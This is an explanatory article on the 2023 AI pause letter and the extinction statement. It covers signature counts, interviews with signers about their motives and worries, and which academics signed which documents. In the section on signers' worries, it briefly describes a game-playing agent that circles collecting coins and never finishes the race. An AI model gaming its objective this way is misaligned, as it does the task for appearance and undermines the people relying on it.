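At least one academic, Ken Holstein, who studied human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the institute to remove his name a day after signing, while scientists were arguing about the best demands to make. He was still worried about the pace of AI, and told WIRED that the field was in a "move fast and break things" phase.

Mostaque stayed on the list and told WIRED it was time to "take a pause for the good of everyone", but he also tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

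### Did 31,810 people sign, or 50,000?

Published totals for the pause letter differ by tens of thousands, even for the same week.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | Over 1,100 | Daily Nous |
| Week of release | More than 30,000 | VICE |
| 31 March 2023 | More than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | The institute's PDF of the letter |
| May 2023 | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
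| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Saved copy of the Future of Life Institute's page |
| Latest figure | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

These figures probably differ because some are counts of names people had submitted and others are counts of names the institute had published. With the public list suspended, Reuters could see about 1,800 names, while people had submitted some 30,000 through the form. Struckman and Kupiec give no source for their figure of 50,000, but it was probably also a count of submissions, including jokes, duplicates and people who never confirmed their email address. The published total is the better figure. It has fallen by 1,895 since February 2026, so the institute must have removed some names, perhaps after further checks or at the signers' request.

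The institute also counted "over 1800 CEOs and over 1500 professors" in its FAQ. The page is dated 31 March, but those two groups alone come to more than 3,300 people, far more than the public list showed that day. The institute must have counted unpublished names or updated the page later. If the total was about 30,000 when the institute made this count, roughly one signer in 20 was a professor.

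### How Struckman and Kupiec studied the early signers

Most of these 1,500 professors never publicly explained why they signed. Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students, tried to ask some of them, sending 143 emails to the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and to early signers from MIT. They offered a half-hour interview or, for people with less time, a choice of two questionnaires. Both questionnaires asked separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

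The 37 contributors came from five continents and included lawyers and company heads. At least 11 were current or retired professors who had signed the letter. One was Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them, so the quotations should be fair.

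Few of them had expected a pause, and Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had. A large majority also did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, as one anonymous contributor put it. Moshe Vardi, who had objected to nearly all of the text, told the students that doomsday "is not upon us". He wouldn't say whether it was coming, but said that people now had to deal with "the clear and present danger".

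All of them agreed that AI was developing too fast, but the letter didn't show what else each of them wanted. Vardi was among three contributors who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would slow research much more than a six-month pause. The pause would have stopped OpenAI from training its next big model, but Perilli, who signed the letter, didn't want the company "to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted regulators to be able to inspect the data and methods behind new models.

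### Whom the signers hoped to reach

Some signers hoped to help the developers. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who had spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher, blamed competition for the speed of development. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought the companies did not want to destroy the world, but that none trusted the others to stop.

A public letter could help a little with this problem, because an executive who wanted to delay a product could point to a thousand experts who had called for delay. Peter Reiner, the neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed companies had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know. Perilli thought this naive. In his view, people who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

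Others were thinking of regulators. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro University in Sweden, hoped to warn politicians as well as the public about the uncontrolled development of language models. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, doubted this would work because he thought governments generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue. Isola was more hopeful about the US government: "They'll probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it."

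Many signers wanted to get the public's attention. Chuck Anderson of Colorado State University had worried for years that poorly reviewed publications and the popular press were giving people a false idea of what AI could do. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

Ricardo Baeza-Yates rejected the letter's request but signed for a more tactical reason. He could see from "the main signatories" that the letter might have an impact, and someone else may have signed because of his name in turn. A list of experts can grow in this way without each new signer independently endorsing the text.

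### What worried them

Most of the worries the students recorded arose because nobody understood how the largest models worked. Barto thought this dangerous because an engineer who gives a system an objective can't know in advance what behaviour will score best on it. The students gave the example of a racing game in which a program told to maximise its score drives in circles collecting coins and never finishes the course. The robot vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research priorities paper is a similar example.

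Barto and Alan Winfield also saw a failure of ordinary engineering, a view that doesn't require any opinion about superintelligence. Barto pointed out that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge doesn't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, asked the students to imagine a railway company that moved fast and broke things. He called the release of poorly understood AI systems "just bad engineering".

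Many of the signers' other worries were about harms that were already possible. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman feared that criminals would clone people's voices from short recordings and demand ransoms for kidnappings that had never happened. He also worried that others might use language models to plan the synthesis of poisons, as researchers had just done with ibuprofen. Isola worried most about weapons. Camilo Rojas of MIT objected to companies presenting ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches and a careless reply could hurt them.

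Several signers worried about trust. Respectable newspapers usually publish a correction when they print something false, and Barto wondered how anyone could build a similar safeguard into a chatbot. Edwards imagined a world in which people believed only what they heard face to face.

Most interviewees mentioned jobs. Reiner expected new kinds of work to appear as well, but thought the change might be the largest in history. Rosman doubted that people could retrain quickly enough, and feared mass unemployment would leave many with no stake in their society's success, which could lead to violence.

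Some signers were angry that companies were profiting from AI at the expense of workers and the public. Winfield pointed to content moderators in Kenya who viewed disturbing material for low pay and without psychological support. He also complained that huge companies were making money from publicly funded discoveries. Reiner thought a few companies were already more powerful than most countries. Very few signers mentioned the environment, although Winfield compared the 50 kilowatts that DeepMind's AlphaGo used during a game of Go with the egg sandwich that a human player needs.

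A few contributors did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher with a doctorate from MIT, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, which equals 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

Every contributor was also hopeful about some part of AI, such as drug discovery or better access to education. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry but said it "should not inhibit research".

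### How far to trust the study

The sample was small, partly self-selected and weighted towards MIT. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 37 contributors rejected the apocalyptic scenario. The share of all 143 people who rejected it could then be anywhere from 21 to 95 per cent, depending on the views of the 106 who didn't reply. The students don't give exact numbers even for those who replied, only phrases such as "almost none" and "several".

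Hindsight may have affected the answers too. Nearly all the dated interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, after a month had passed without a pause. People who had hoped for one in March might not have wanted to admit it.

The students also sympathised with the letter. They organised their course paper around Moloch, a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" that stands for the pressures that drive competitors towards results none of them wants. Only Tegmark had used the name, and the students applied it to the other signers' remarks. They ended with a plea for their field to slow down. Their sympathy could have led them to make the signers sound more united than they were, but it gave them no obvious reason to exaggerate how many disagreed with the letter.

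Academics' statements to journalists when the letter came out support the students' main findings. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the hundred-year study of AI that Eric Horvitz had set up in 2014. He told WIRED that he didn't agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He wanted "a little bit of experience" of how people used and misused current models before companies raced to build the next one. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect "but the spirit is right", and told Perrigo that there were serious risks in both the near and far term.

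Even the letter's main supporters talked a good deal about politics. At a press conference the day after its release, Bengio said that governments needed the six months to understand and audit the new systems. He also worried about the concentration of power and the effect of AI tools on democracy. Tegmark's worst case was humans gradually losing control of civilisation, but he described the current risk as losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies".

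### What became of the pause

No laboratory announced a pause. Microsoft and Google did not respond to WIRED's questions about the letter. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 after training it and was not training GPT-5. This was not an agreement to pause. A company may go months between its largest training runs while it prepares the next one, and outsiders can't distinguish a pause from an ordinary gap without a public commitment and some means of checking.

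Altman criticised the letter for lacking enough "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). This was fair, because the signers had said little about what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. But OpenAI was best placed to supply that detail, since only it knew how much computation GPT-4 had taken.

Governments did not step in either, and there was still no moratorium when the extinction statement came out at the end of May, as Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted. By July Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, which Fortune (2023) reported was meant to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction. The pause would have allowed this, because it applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4. But Musk was now joining the "out-of-control race" criticized in the letter he had signed.

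Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that, six months after the letter, companies and consumers had "only accelerated their adoption of the technology". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) collected statements from prominent signers. Marcus was the gloomiest of the professors, writing that despite much talk and many photo opportunities, "no new laws have passed" and no major company had promised to reveal what data it trained its models on. Bengio and Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, were encouraged that governments were so willing to discuss the subject. Russell had once compared humanity to an office that sends an automatic out-of-office reply to a warning from approaching aliens. He thought governments had now finally read the email.

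According to The Decoder, Tegmark considered the letter a success despite the lack of a pause, because the dangers of AI had become a mainstream subject. This matches what many early signers told Struckman and Kupiec in the spring, that they had signed mainly to be heard. Tegmark still wanted companies to stop until there were globally accepted safety standards.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies made a related request in July 2026. Their open letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Nobody from OpenAI had signed the 2023 letter in its first days.

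## Why was the 2023 extinction statement only one sentence long?

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but disagreed about specific risks and how to prevent them. The Center had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". The short statement also left OpenAI's leaders much less to object to than the pause letter of March 2023. They did not sign that letter, but several of them signed the extinction statement two months later.

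### What a signer agreed to

The 22-word statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

On a literal reading, a signer accepts that AI could cause extinction but gives no probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 could reasonably sign, since a risk of that size still means 8 million expected deaths, somewhat more than the official worldwide toll of Covid-19 at the time. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10 could also sign, so readers can't tell from a signature which estimate is closer to the signer's own.

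The sentence also gives no date. Hendrycks said nobody was blaming GPT-4 or ChatGPT for these dangers, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, an Associated Press story. He compared the signers to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb.

The statement also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. In a critical reply, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that "risks from AI" is ambiguous but suggests a rogue machine acting on its own. They thought that people using AI recklessly or maliciously were likely to do the same harm much sooner. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped to push for the statement, took a broader view than the one they criticised. He told the Associated Press that he wasn't "wedded to some particular kind of risk" and that an AI system could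 threaten humanity without being self-aware or setting its own goals.

Bova reported in *Entrepreneur* that Hendrycks had separately emailed CBS MoneyWatch a list of mechanisms, including AI-designed bioweapons, global misinformation and a growing dependence on AI that would make it hard to switch off. Andrew Ng, who had belonged to the sceptical panel of 2009, wrote in his newsletter column *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he really respected some of the signers, and he called for more discussion of this kind about realistic risks.

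"Global priority" is the statement's most demanding phrase. Lazar and his co-authors argued that global priorities should be humanity's most important and urgent problems. In 2023 there was still a pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war a more immediate threat. They doubted that extinction from AI was equally pressing. A signer could reply that the wording is "a global priority", not "the top global priority", and that a government can have several. "Mitigating" is also mild, since it means reducing a risk, which a company can claim to do while it trains its next model.

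"Alongside" can mean that AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, or that the danger is equally large. Schneier, who signed without believing that AI posed a risk of extinction, meant the first. He thought people could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The wording allows this reading, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could be a disaster for society without killing everyone. Lazar and his co-authors also pointed out that climate change was missing, though "such as" shows the list was not meant to be complete.

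A later survey shows how easily people can agree with a mild statement about a severe risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

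### Researchers who think they are alone

The Center for AI Safety explains its aims in a 78-word introduction, more than three times as long as the statement. The aims are to make it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

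Hendrycks believed that many researchers had kept quiet about their worries because they thought few colleagues shared them. He told Roose of a "very common misconception, even in the A.I. community", that there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people expressed such worries in private. Krueger said that people used to mock him for his concerns. He thought some scientists hesitated to speak up because they didn't want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".

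Suppose ten researchers work on the same corridor, and six of them privately think AI might cause a catastrophe. Each of the six would say so if at least three colleagues did too, but none of them wants to be the only one, so they all stay quiet. Each worried researcher then sees nine silent colleagues, concludes that the worry is rare, and has even more reason not to speak.

Privately telling each researcher that six of the ten were worried might not help, because none would know that the others had been told. A worried researcher could still expect the other five to stay silent and the four sceptics to find her eccentric. If an organiser instead asks each person separately to sign and publishes all six names on the same day, nobody has to go first, and each signer has five companions, two more than she needed. The sceptics can read the list too, and everyone knows that they can.

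According to Roose, the Center first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached several of the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Hinton was a good person to start with because he had left Google that month to speak more freely and had little to fear for his career. A junior researcher who shared his concern could point to his signature.

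A list of signatories doesn't show how many people declined to sign or were never asked. Six signatures look the same whether they come from a small group or from 600 people. A public list can therefore correct the belief that only a handful of experts are worried, but it can't show that most experts are.

### Had researchers really misjudged one another?

Hendrycks and Krueger both wanted the statement to succeed, and their accounts of silent colleagues are anecdotes. A survey from a year earlier provides better evidence. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the opinions of 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots, and their guesses about what share of their colleagues would agree with each opinion.

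Some of the guesses were very wrong. On average, respondents expected 47 per cent to agree that bigger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. This was the largest error in the survey, and it is the same kind of mistake as the one in the corridor example.

But the researchers guessed their colleagues' views much more accurately on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and the researchers' guesses about their colleagues were split in much the same way. Michael and colleagues concluded that the community knew this was controversial. They also found that 36 per cent thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this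 century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected that the comparison was too strong and would have accepted a milder one.

These results weaken Hendrycks's account, at least for one field, but don't refute it. Respondents who expected about half of their colleagues to care about AGI did not think the subject interested only a handful. But a researcher can think AGI important without fearing extinction, and the respondents were only about 5 per cent of those eligible. They were disproportionately American, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter. Someone may also know from a survey that a third of her colleagues are worried without knowing which ones, or whether they would admit it to a journalist, whereas the extinction statement listed names.

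### How a short text avoided the pause letter's problems

The signers of the pause letter asked for a specific policy, which gave people who shared their concern a reason to refuse. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the idea of a voluntary pause, KSL reported. The extinction statement proposed no policy, and its signers included Microsoft's chief technology and chief scientific officers, the head of Google DeepMind and two Google executives who led the company's work on AI policy.

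The Center's statement also cited nobody. In March, four AI experts had expressed concern, to Reuters or publicly, about the pause letter's use of their research. One of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, signed the extinction statement two months later. This suggests that at least some of the opposition to the pause letter was to its contents and not to warnings about AI in general.

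Seth Lazar's name had appeared on the pause letter, but he became one of the extinction statement's first academic critics. Keeping the statement short removed many grounds for disagreement, but it also created a new one, because the statement proposed no action for people to support.

A short list of signers was also easier to check. At five minutes a name, one person could check 376 signatures in about 31 hours, while 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The pause letter's organisers had to suspend their public list when false names appeared on it. The extinction statement's organisers published only people they considered notable enough, and new signers had to wait. By 2024 the Center for AI Safety was asking for a work email address, a job title and an affiliation, and sending each person a verification message. This screening made impostors less likely,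 but it also meant the Center decided whose concern the public would see.

### How the Center arranged the names

The Center for AI Safety divided the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A copy of its page from 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release, has about 376 names.

| Label | Names | Of these, professors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientists | 161 | 103 |
| Other Notable Figures | 214 | 148 |
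| No label | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 376 | 251 |

These figures include assistant, associate and retired professors as well as full ones. They are consistent with the organisers' claim that over 100 professors of AI signed. Two-thirds of the signers were professors, but most worked in subjects other than AI, from philosophy and physics to music.

The labels are only a rough guide to expertise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are listed as AI scientists, while Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed as a notable figure. This seems fair, since Hassabis and Amodei had done AI research. But Nelma Moreira, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Porto, is also listed as a notable figure, and the physicist Max Tegmark is listed as an AI scientist. The sign-up form had a box marked "I am an AI scientist", so the labels probably depended partly on how signers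 described themselves, which may explain some of these cases.

Some entries show two employers, such as New York University and Anthropic for Samuel Bowman, and Princeton and Google DeepMind for Elad Hazan. Other connections are harder to spot. The list describes Dustin Moskovitz as the head of the software company Asana, but he was also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which had given the Center millions of dollars.

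The Center for AI Safety listed two professors first, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed by three chief executives, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, rather than ordering the names alphabetically. The top five names were therefore a poor guide to a list made up mostly of professors. The Center also began its press release's summary of notable signers with the three chief executives. Many journalists similarly emphasized executives. The *New York Times* headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders", and DW's headline was *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

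Nobody in Meta's leadership had signed the statement when it was released. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, was the only one of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning not to have signed. The Center kept adding names after the release, including Bill Gates, the philosopher Peter Singer and one research scientist from Meta.

### Did signing cost anything?

Signing the extinction statement did not commit anyone to do anything, whether stopping an experiment, as the biologists had in 1974, or even supporting a law. Lazar and his co-authors pressed this point by asking when the signers expected the danger to arrive. They argued that if signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call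 for the elimination of these systems instead of trying to make them safe. If the danger was further off, as Lazar and his co-authors believed most signers thought, then harms that AI was already causing should come first. In either case, they wanted people to focus less on what to worry about "and more on what we should do".

This is a strong objection to the executives, whose companies were racing to build more powerful models. It is less convincing as a general argument, because a distant danger can still need early work. If a disaster is ten years away and preparing for it takes ten years, the preparations have to start now, although nobody has to shut anything down today. Hendrycks made a similar point in the press release, saying that pandemics had not been "on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. The climate writer Bill McKibben,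 who signed the statement, thought that after the failure to heed early warnings about climate change, it would be smart to think AI through "before it's all a done deal".

The organisers also denied that they were neglecting present harms. Hendrycks told the Associated Press that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products while starting to deal with possible catastrophes. A week after the statement's release, the Center for AI Safety endorsed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. One was to make developers legally liable for harm caused by their systems, such as copyright infringement or help with a chemical weapon. The other was to ensure that people could override an AI system's decisions. The endorsement committed only the Center, because the statement's signatories had agreed only to its single sentence.

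Some signers had already proposed remedies. About a week before the release, Altman and two other OpenAI executives called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman also supported government licences for the most advanced models. Lazar and his co-authors thought the industry leaders' proposals would make those leaders' companies more powerful. This dispute supports Hendrycks's decision to leave remedies out, because including any of these proposals would probably have driven some signers away.

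A signature that requires nothing of the signer is also weak evidence of what they believe. Critics suspected that the executives had signed the statement as a form of marketing, and the executives could not prove otherwise by signing it. The professors had less to gain and, at least at first, could have lost some respect by publicly endorsing the word "extinction", which Krueger called historically the most controversial of the risks.

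The first few academics to sign risked looking foolish, but later signatories were joining Hinton, Bengio and many others. Signing took less courage as the statement made fear of extinction from AI more respectable.

The headlines that followed caused problems for Schneier, who ended his explanation by writing that he should learn "not to sign on to group statements".

The extinction statement could have proposed a remedy and still been short. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition and is only eight words longer. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it as building on earlier letters, including the Center's own. If the Center had written something similar in 2023, it would probably have lost the signatures of Altman and Hassabis, whose companies had just rejected a six-month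 pause.

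## Which academics signed, and did they represent their field?

Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed all four documents, but many of the professors who signed the 2015 letter did not. The table shows which of the documents each of fifteen well-known academics signed.

| Academic | University and other posts | 2015 letter | Asilomar AI Principles | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
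| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal; Mila | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Toronto; Google until May 2023 | Yes | – | No | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | New York University; Facebook (later Meta) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Yes | Attended | No | – |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Yes | Attended | Yes | Yes |
| Toby Walsh | New South Wales | Yes | Yes | – | – |
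| Moshe Vardi | Rice | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Oren Etzioni | Washington; Allen Institute for AI | Yes | Attended | – | – |
| Peter Norvig | Stanford; Google | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley; Google DeepMind from 2024 | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | – | – | – | Yes |
| Andrew Barto | Massachusetts | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Max Tegmark | MIT; Future of Life Institute | Yes | Organiser | Yes | Yes |
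| Nick Bostrom | Oxford | Yes | Attended | – | – |

"No" means that the person publicly rejected the document or that a reporter established that they had not signed it. A dash means only that no signature is confirmed. The person may have refused, never heard from the organisers, or be among the thousands of less prominent signatories.

The evidence of who signed is best for the 2015 letter and the extinction statement. *AI Magazine* printed the early signers of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter in the order they signed, and an October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page lists about 690 names for the extinction statement. For the pause letter, Daily Nous named Bengio, Russell and Tegmark as signers on the day it came out. Selman was also near the top of the list, and Vardi and Barto told Struckman and Kupiec why they signed.

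The column for the Asilomar AI Principles is the least complete. The Future of Life Institute quoted Bengio, Dragan and Walsh as signers, and *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, adds Russell and LeCun. Some of the people marked "attended" probably signed too. Selman is the most likely to have signed, because the institute interviewed him about the principles.

### Did Hinton sign the pause letter?

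Hinton did not sign the pause letter, although at least one website that collects signatories' names lists him. Metz (2023) interviewed him for the *New York Times* article *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* and reported that he had signed neither that letter nor a milder one from leaders of AAAI. He had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he left his job.

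Hinton also disagreed with the request. He told NPR in May 2023 that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China would not. He signed the extinction statement that month and was the most famous scientist to warn about AI in 2023, which is probably why he was mistakenly thought to have signed both of that year's documents.

### Why some signers went further and others stopped

Hinton and Bengio both said they had changed their minds about how soon AI might match or surpass people. When Hinton signed the 2015 letter, he believed AI smarter than people was far off. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told Metz, and he no longer thought so. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might arrive within a few years.

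Discussing the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, Bengio told the Future of Life Institute that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or maliciously, and that a more egalitarian society would reduce this danger. In 2023 he still worried about misuse, but he was also warning that people might lose control of AI systems.

LeCun's opinion seems to have changed much less than the documents did. He could sign a call for research in 2015 without thinking that AI threatened humanity. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the premise of the pause letter. After the extinction statement came out, he wrote that AI researchers' most common reaction to such prophecies was "face palming". He argued that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone had a design for AI as clever as a dog.

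Dietterich said on Twitter that he had not signed the pause letter. He thought its rhetoric was scary and its policy proposals useless or missing. His objections are consistent with the doubts about doomsday scenarios that he and Eric Horvitz published in 2015.

Dragan signed the extinction statement without obviously changing her mind. "Robots aren't going to try to revolt against humanity," she told the institute in 2017, but she expected them to optimise whatever people told them to do, so people needed to specify the world they actually wanted. That view is compatible with the statement, because a system could do catastrophic harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal without rebelling.

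In 2017, Walsh worried mainly about nearer-term weapons. He told the institute that armies were about to field "stupid AI" that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians and that despots and terrorists would use. The principle on autonomous weapons covered this fear. The later statement about extinction fits it less well, but Walsh may be missing from its list of signatories for other reasons.

Selman's interest in AI safety grew as research on it progressed. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), he said the highlight of the 2017 conference was how much progress the field had made on safety since the Puerto Rico meeting two years earlier, and he mentioned the "serious technical research" at the workshop held beforehand. He had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, so his signature on the extinction statement reflects one of the largest changes in position among the people in the table.

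Vardi signed the extinction statement even though he had objected to nearly every line of the pause letter, which he also signed. Struckman and Kupiec also quoted Barto, Phillip Isola, Benjamin Rosman and Alessandro Saffiotti, who signed both texts too. Alan Winfield, Benjamin Kuipers, Peter Reiner and Ricardo Baeza-Yates are not on the Center for AI Safety's list of the extinction statement's signatories. Bruce Schneier was still on it in October 2024, more than a year after he regretted signing.

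### How many of the 2015 signers reached the extinction statement?

Of the roughly 110 early signers listed in *AI Magazine*, 37 (about a third) were also on the extinction statement's list in October 2024. A few of the others could not have signed, such as Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018.

The missing two-thirds include much of the AI establishment that had made the 2015 letter so respectable. Besides Dietterich and LeCun, they include Francesca Rossi, Michael Wooldridge, Leslie Kaelbling, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes, Dan Weld and Henry Kautz. Of the eight members of the 2009 panel who signed early in 2015, only three (Horvitz, Selman and Alan Mackworth) are on the later list.

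People who work professionally on the risks of superintelligence, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and Toby Ord, were more likely to sign both the 2015 letter and the extinction statement. One would expect this if the letter appealed to people with a wide range of opinions and the statement to a narrower range. The combined total of signatories is therefore not a measure of support for the extinction statement's stronger claim.

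The extinction statement still attracted many AI researchers whom the 2015 organisers had not listed as early signers. They included Barto, Song and dozens of younger professors, several of whom were students in 2015 or had not yet started their research careers. Jacob Steinhardt, for instance, signed the 2015 letter as a doctoral student at Stanford and the extinction statement as an assistant professor at Berkeley.

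### Disciplines and universities

The early signers of the 2015 letter were mostly AI researchers, with some physicists, philosophers and investors. The extinction statement drew signers from a much wider range of fields. By October 2024, at least 18 professors of physics or astronomy had signed it, and 25 entries mentioned philosophy. Other signers included climate scientists, lawyers, psychologists, doctors, a professor of art and a professor of linguistics.

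Some of these people knew a lot about related dangers. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, helped invent public-key cryptography and has written about the risk of nuclear war. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, studies how to prevent engineered pandemics. But an astronomer's signature is weak evidence about machine learning.

Wealthy English-speaking universities dominate the list. Oxford appears in 18 entries, Toronto in 15, and MIT and Stanford in about a dozen each. Toronto's large share is probably due in part to Hinton, who taught there for decades.

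The order of the names suggests that signatures spread through departments and disciplines. Nine of Toronto's 15 academics are listed with only a few other names between them, and further down are runs of physicists, philosophers and psychologists. Colleagues may have persuaded one another, or the organisers may have written to one discipline at a time. The Center may also have sorted some of the names afterwards. In any case, such a list depends heavily on whom the organisers and early signers knew.

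### Countries

The 2015 letter's early list of signatories was almost entirely Western. Most of the professors on it worked in the United States, Britain or Canada, with a few in Australia and continental Europe. None was listed with a university in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

The extinction statement had a better geographic spread. The Center's list in October 2024 included five academics in mainland China, six in Japan, five in South Korea, seven in Latin America and five in Africa. The Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University and former president of the technology company Baidu, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The organisers placed both near the top of the list.

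Five is very few for a country that produces a very large share of the world's AI research. Chinese academics may have disagreed with the statement, but they also had other reasons to hesitate, such as political caution about foreign campaigns. They were also less likely to come across an English-language statement from an American nonprofit. The list of signatories doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

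### Academics with industry posts

At least eight professors who signed the extinction statement listed a company post as well as a university one. David Silver, Elad Hazan and Karl Tuyls worked at Google DeepMind, while Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse worked at Anthropic. The other three were Michal Pechoucek of the security company Gen Digital, Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company Silo AI, and Dominique Monlezun, a cardiologist who was also a chief data scientist.

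Eight is certainly too low, because signers chose how to describe themselves. The Center lists Scott Aaronson only as a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, but he was spending two years working on safety at OpenAI when the statement came out. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is listed only as a professor at the Hebrew University, although he was also chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Dragan's entry still listed only Berkeley in October 2024, months after she started leading safety work at Google DeepMind.

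The 2015 letter has the reverse problem, since the Future of Life Institute describes LeCun as head of Facebook's AI laboratory and leaves out his chair at New York University. Etzioni likewise appears only as head of the Allen Institute for AI. The boundary between universities and companies is commonly blurred in AI, where firms have the computing power and professors often take leave to use it, so any exact count of "independent" academics is rather artificial.

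Pause letter signers described themselves at greater length than most. e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) listed some of the early names and remarked that "these folks sure do love their titles and awards". The signers' titles help readers judge them individually but don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

### The counter-letters of 2023

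Other experts responded to the warnings of 2023 with letters of their own. On 5 April, a week after the pause letter, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI published *Working Together on Our Future with AI*. The signatories included Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They emphasised what AI could do for healthcare, education and the climate. They also acknowledged that AI systems make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, help bad actors and affect jobs, and they wanted researchers, companies and governments to cooperate on these problems. They did not call for a pause or discuss extinction.

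The AAAI letter is much closer in spirit to the 2015 letter than the pause letter is. The AAAI and 2015 letters are both optimistic about AI and ask for more research, and several people had a part in both. The AAAI leaders were not united against warnings about extinction, though, since Horvitz signed the extinction statement less than two months after the AAAI letter.

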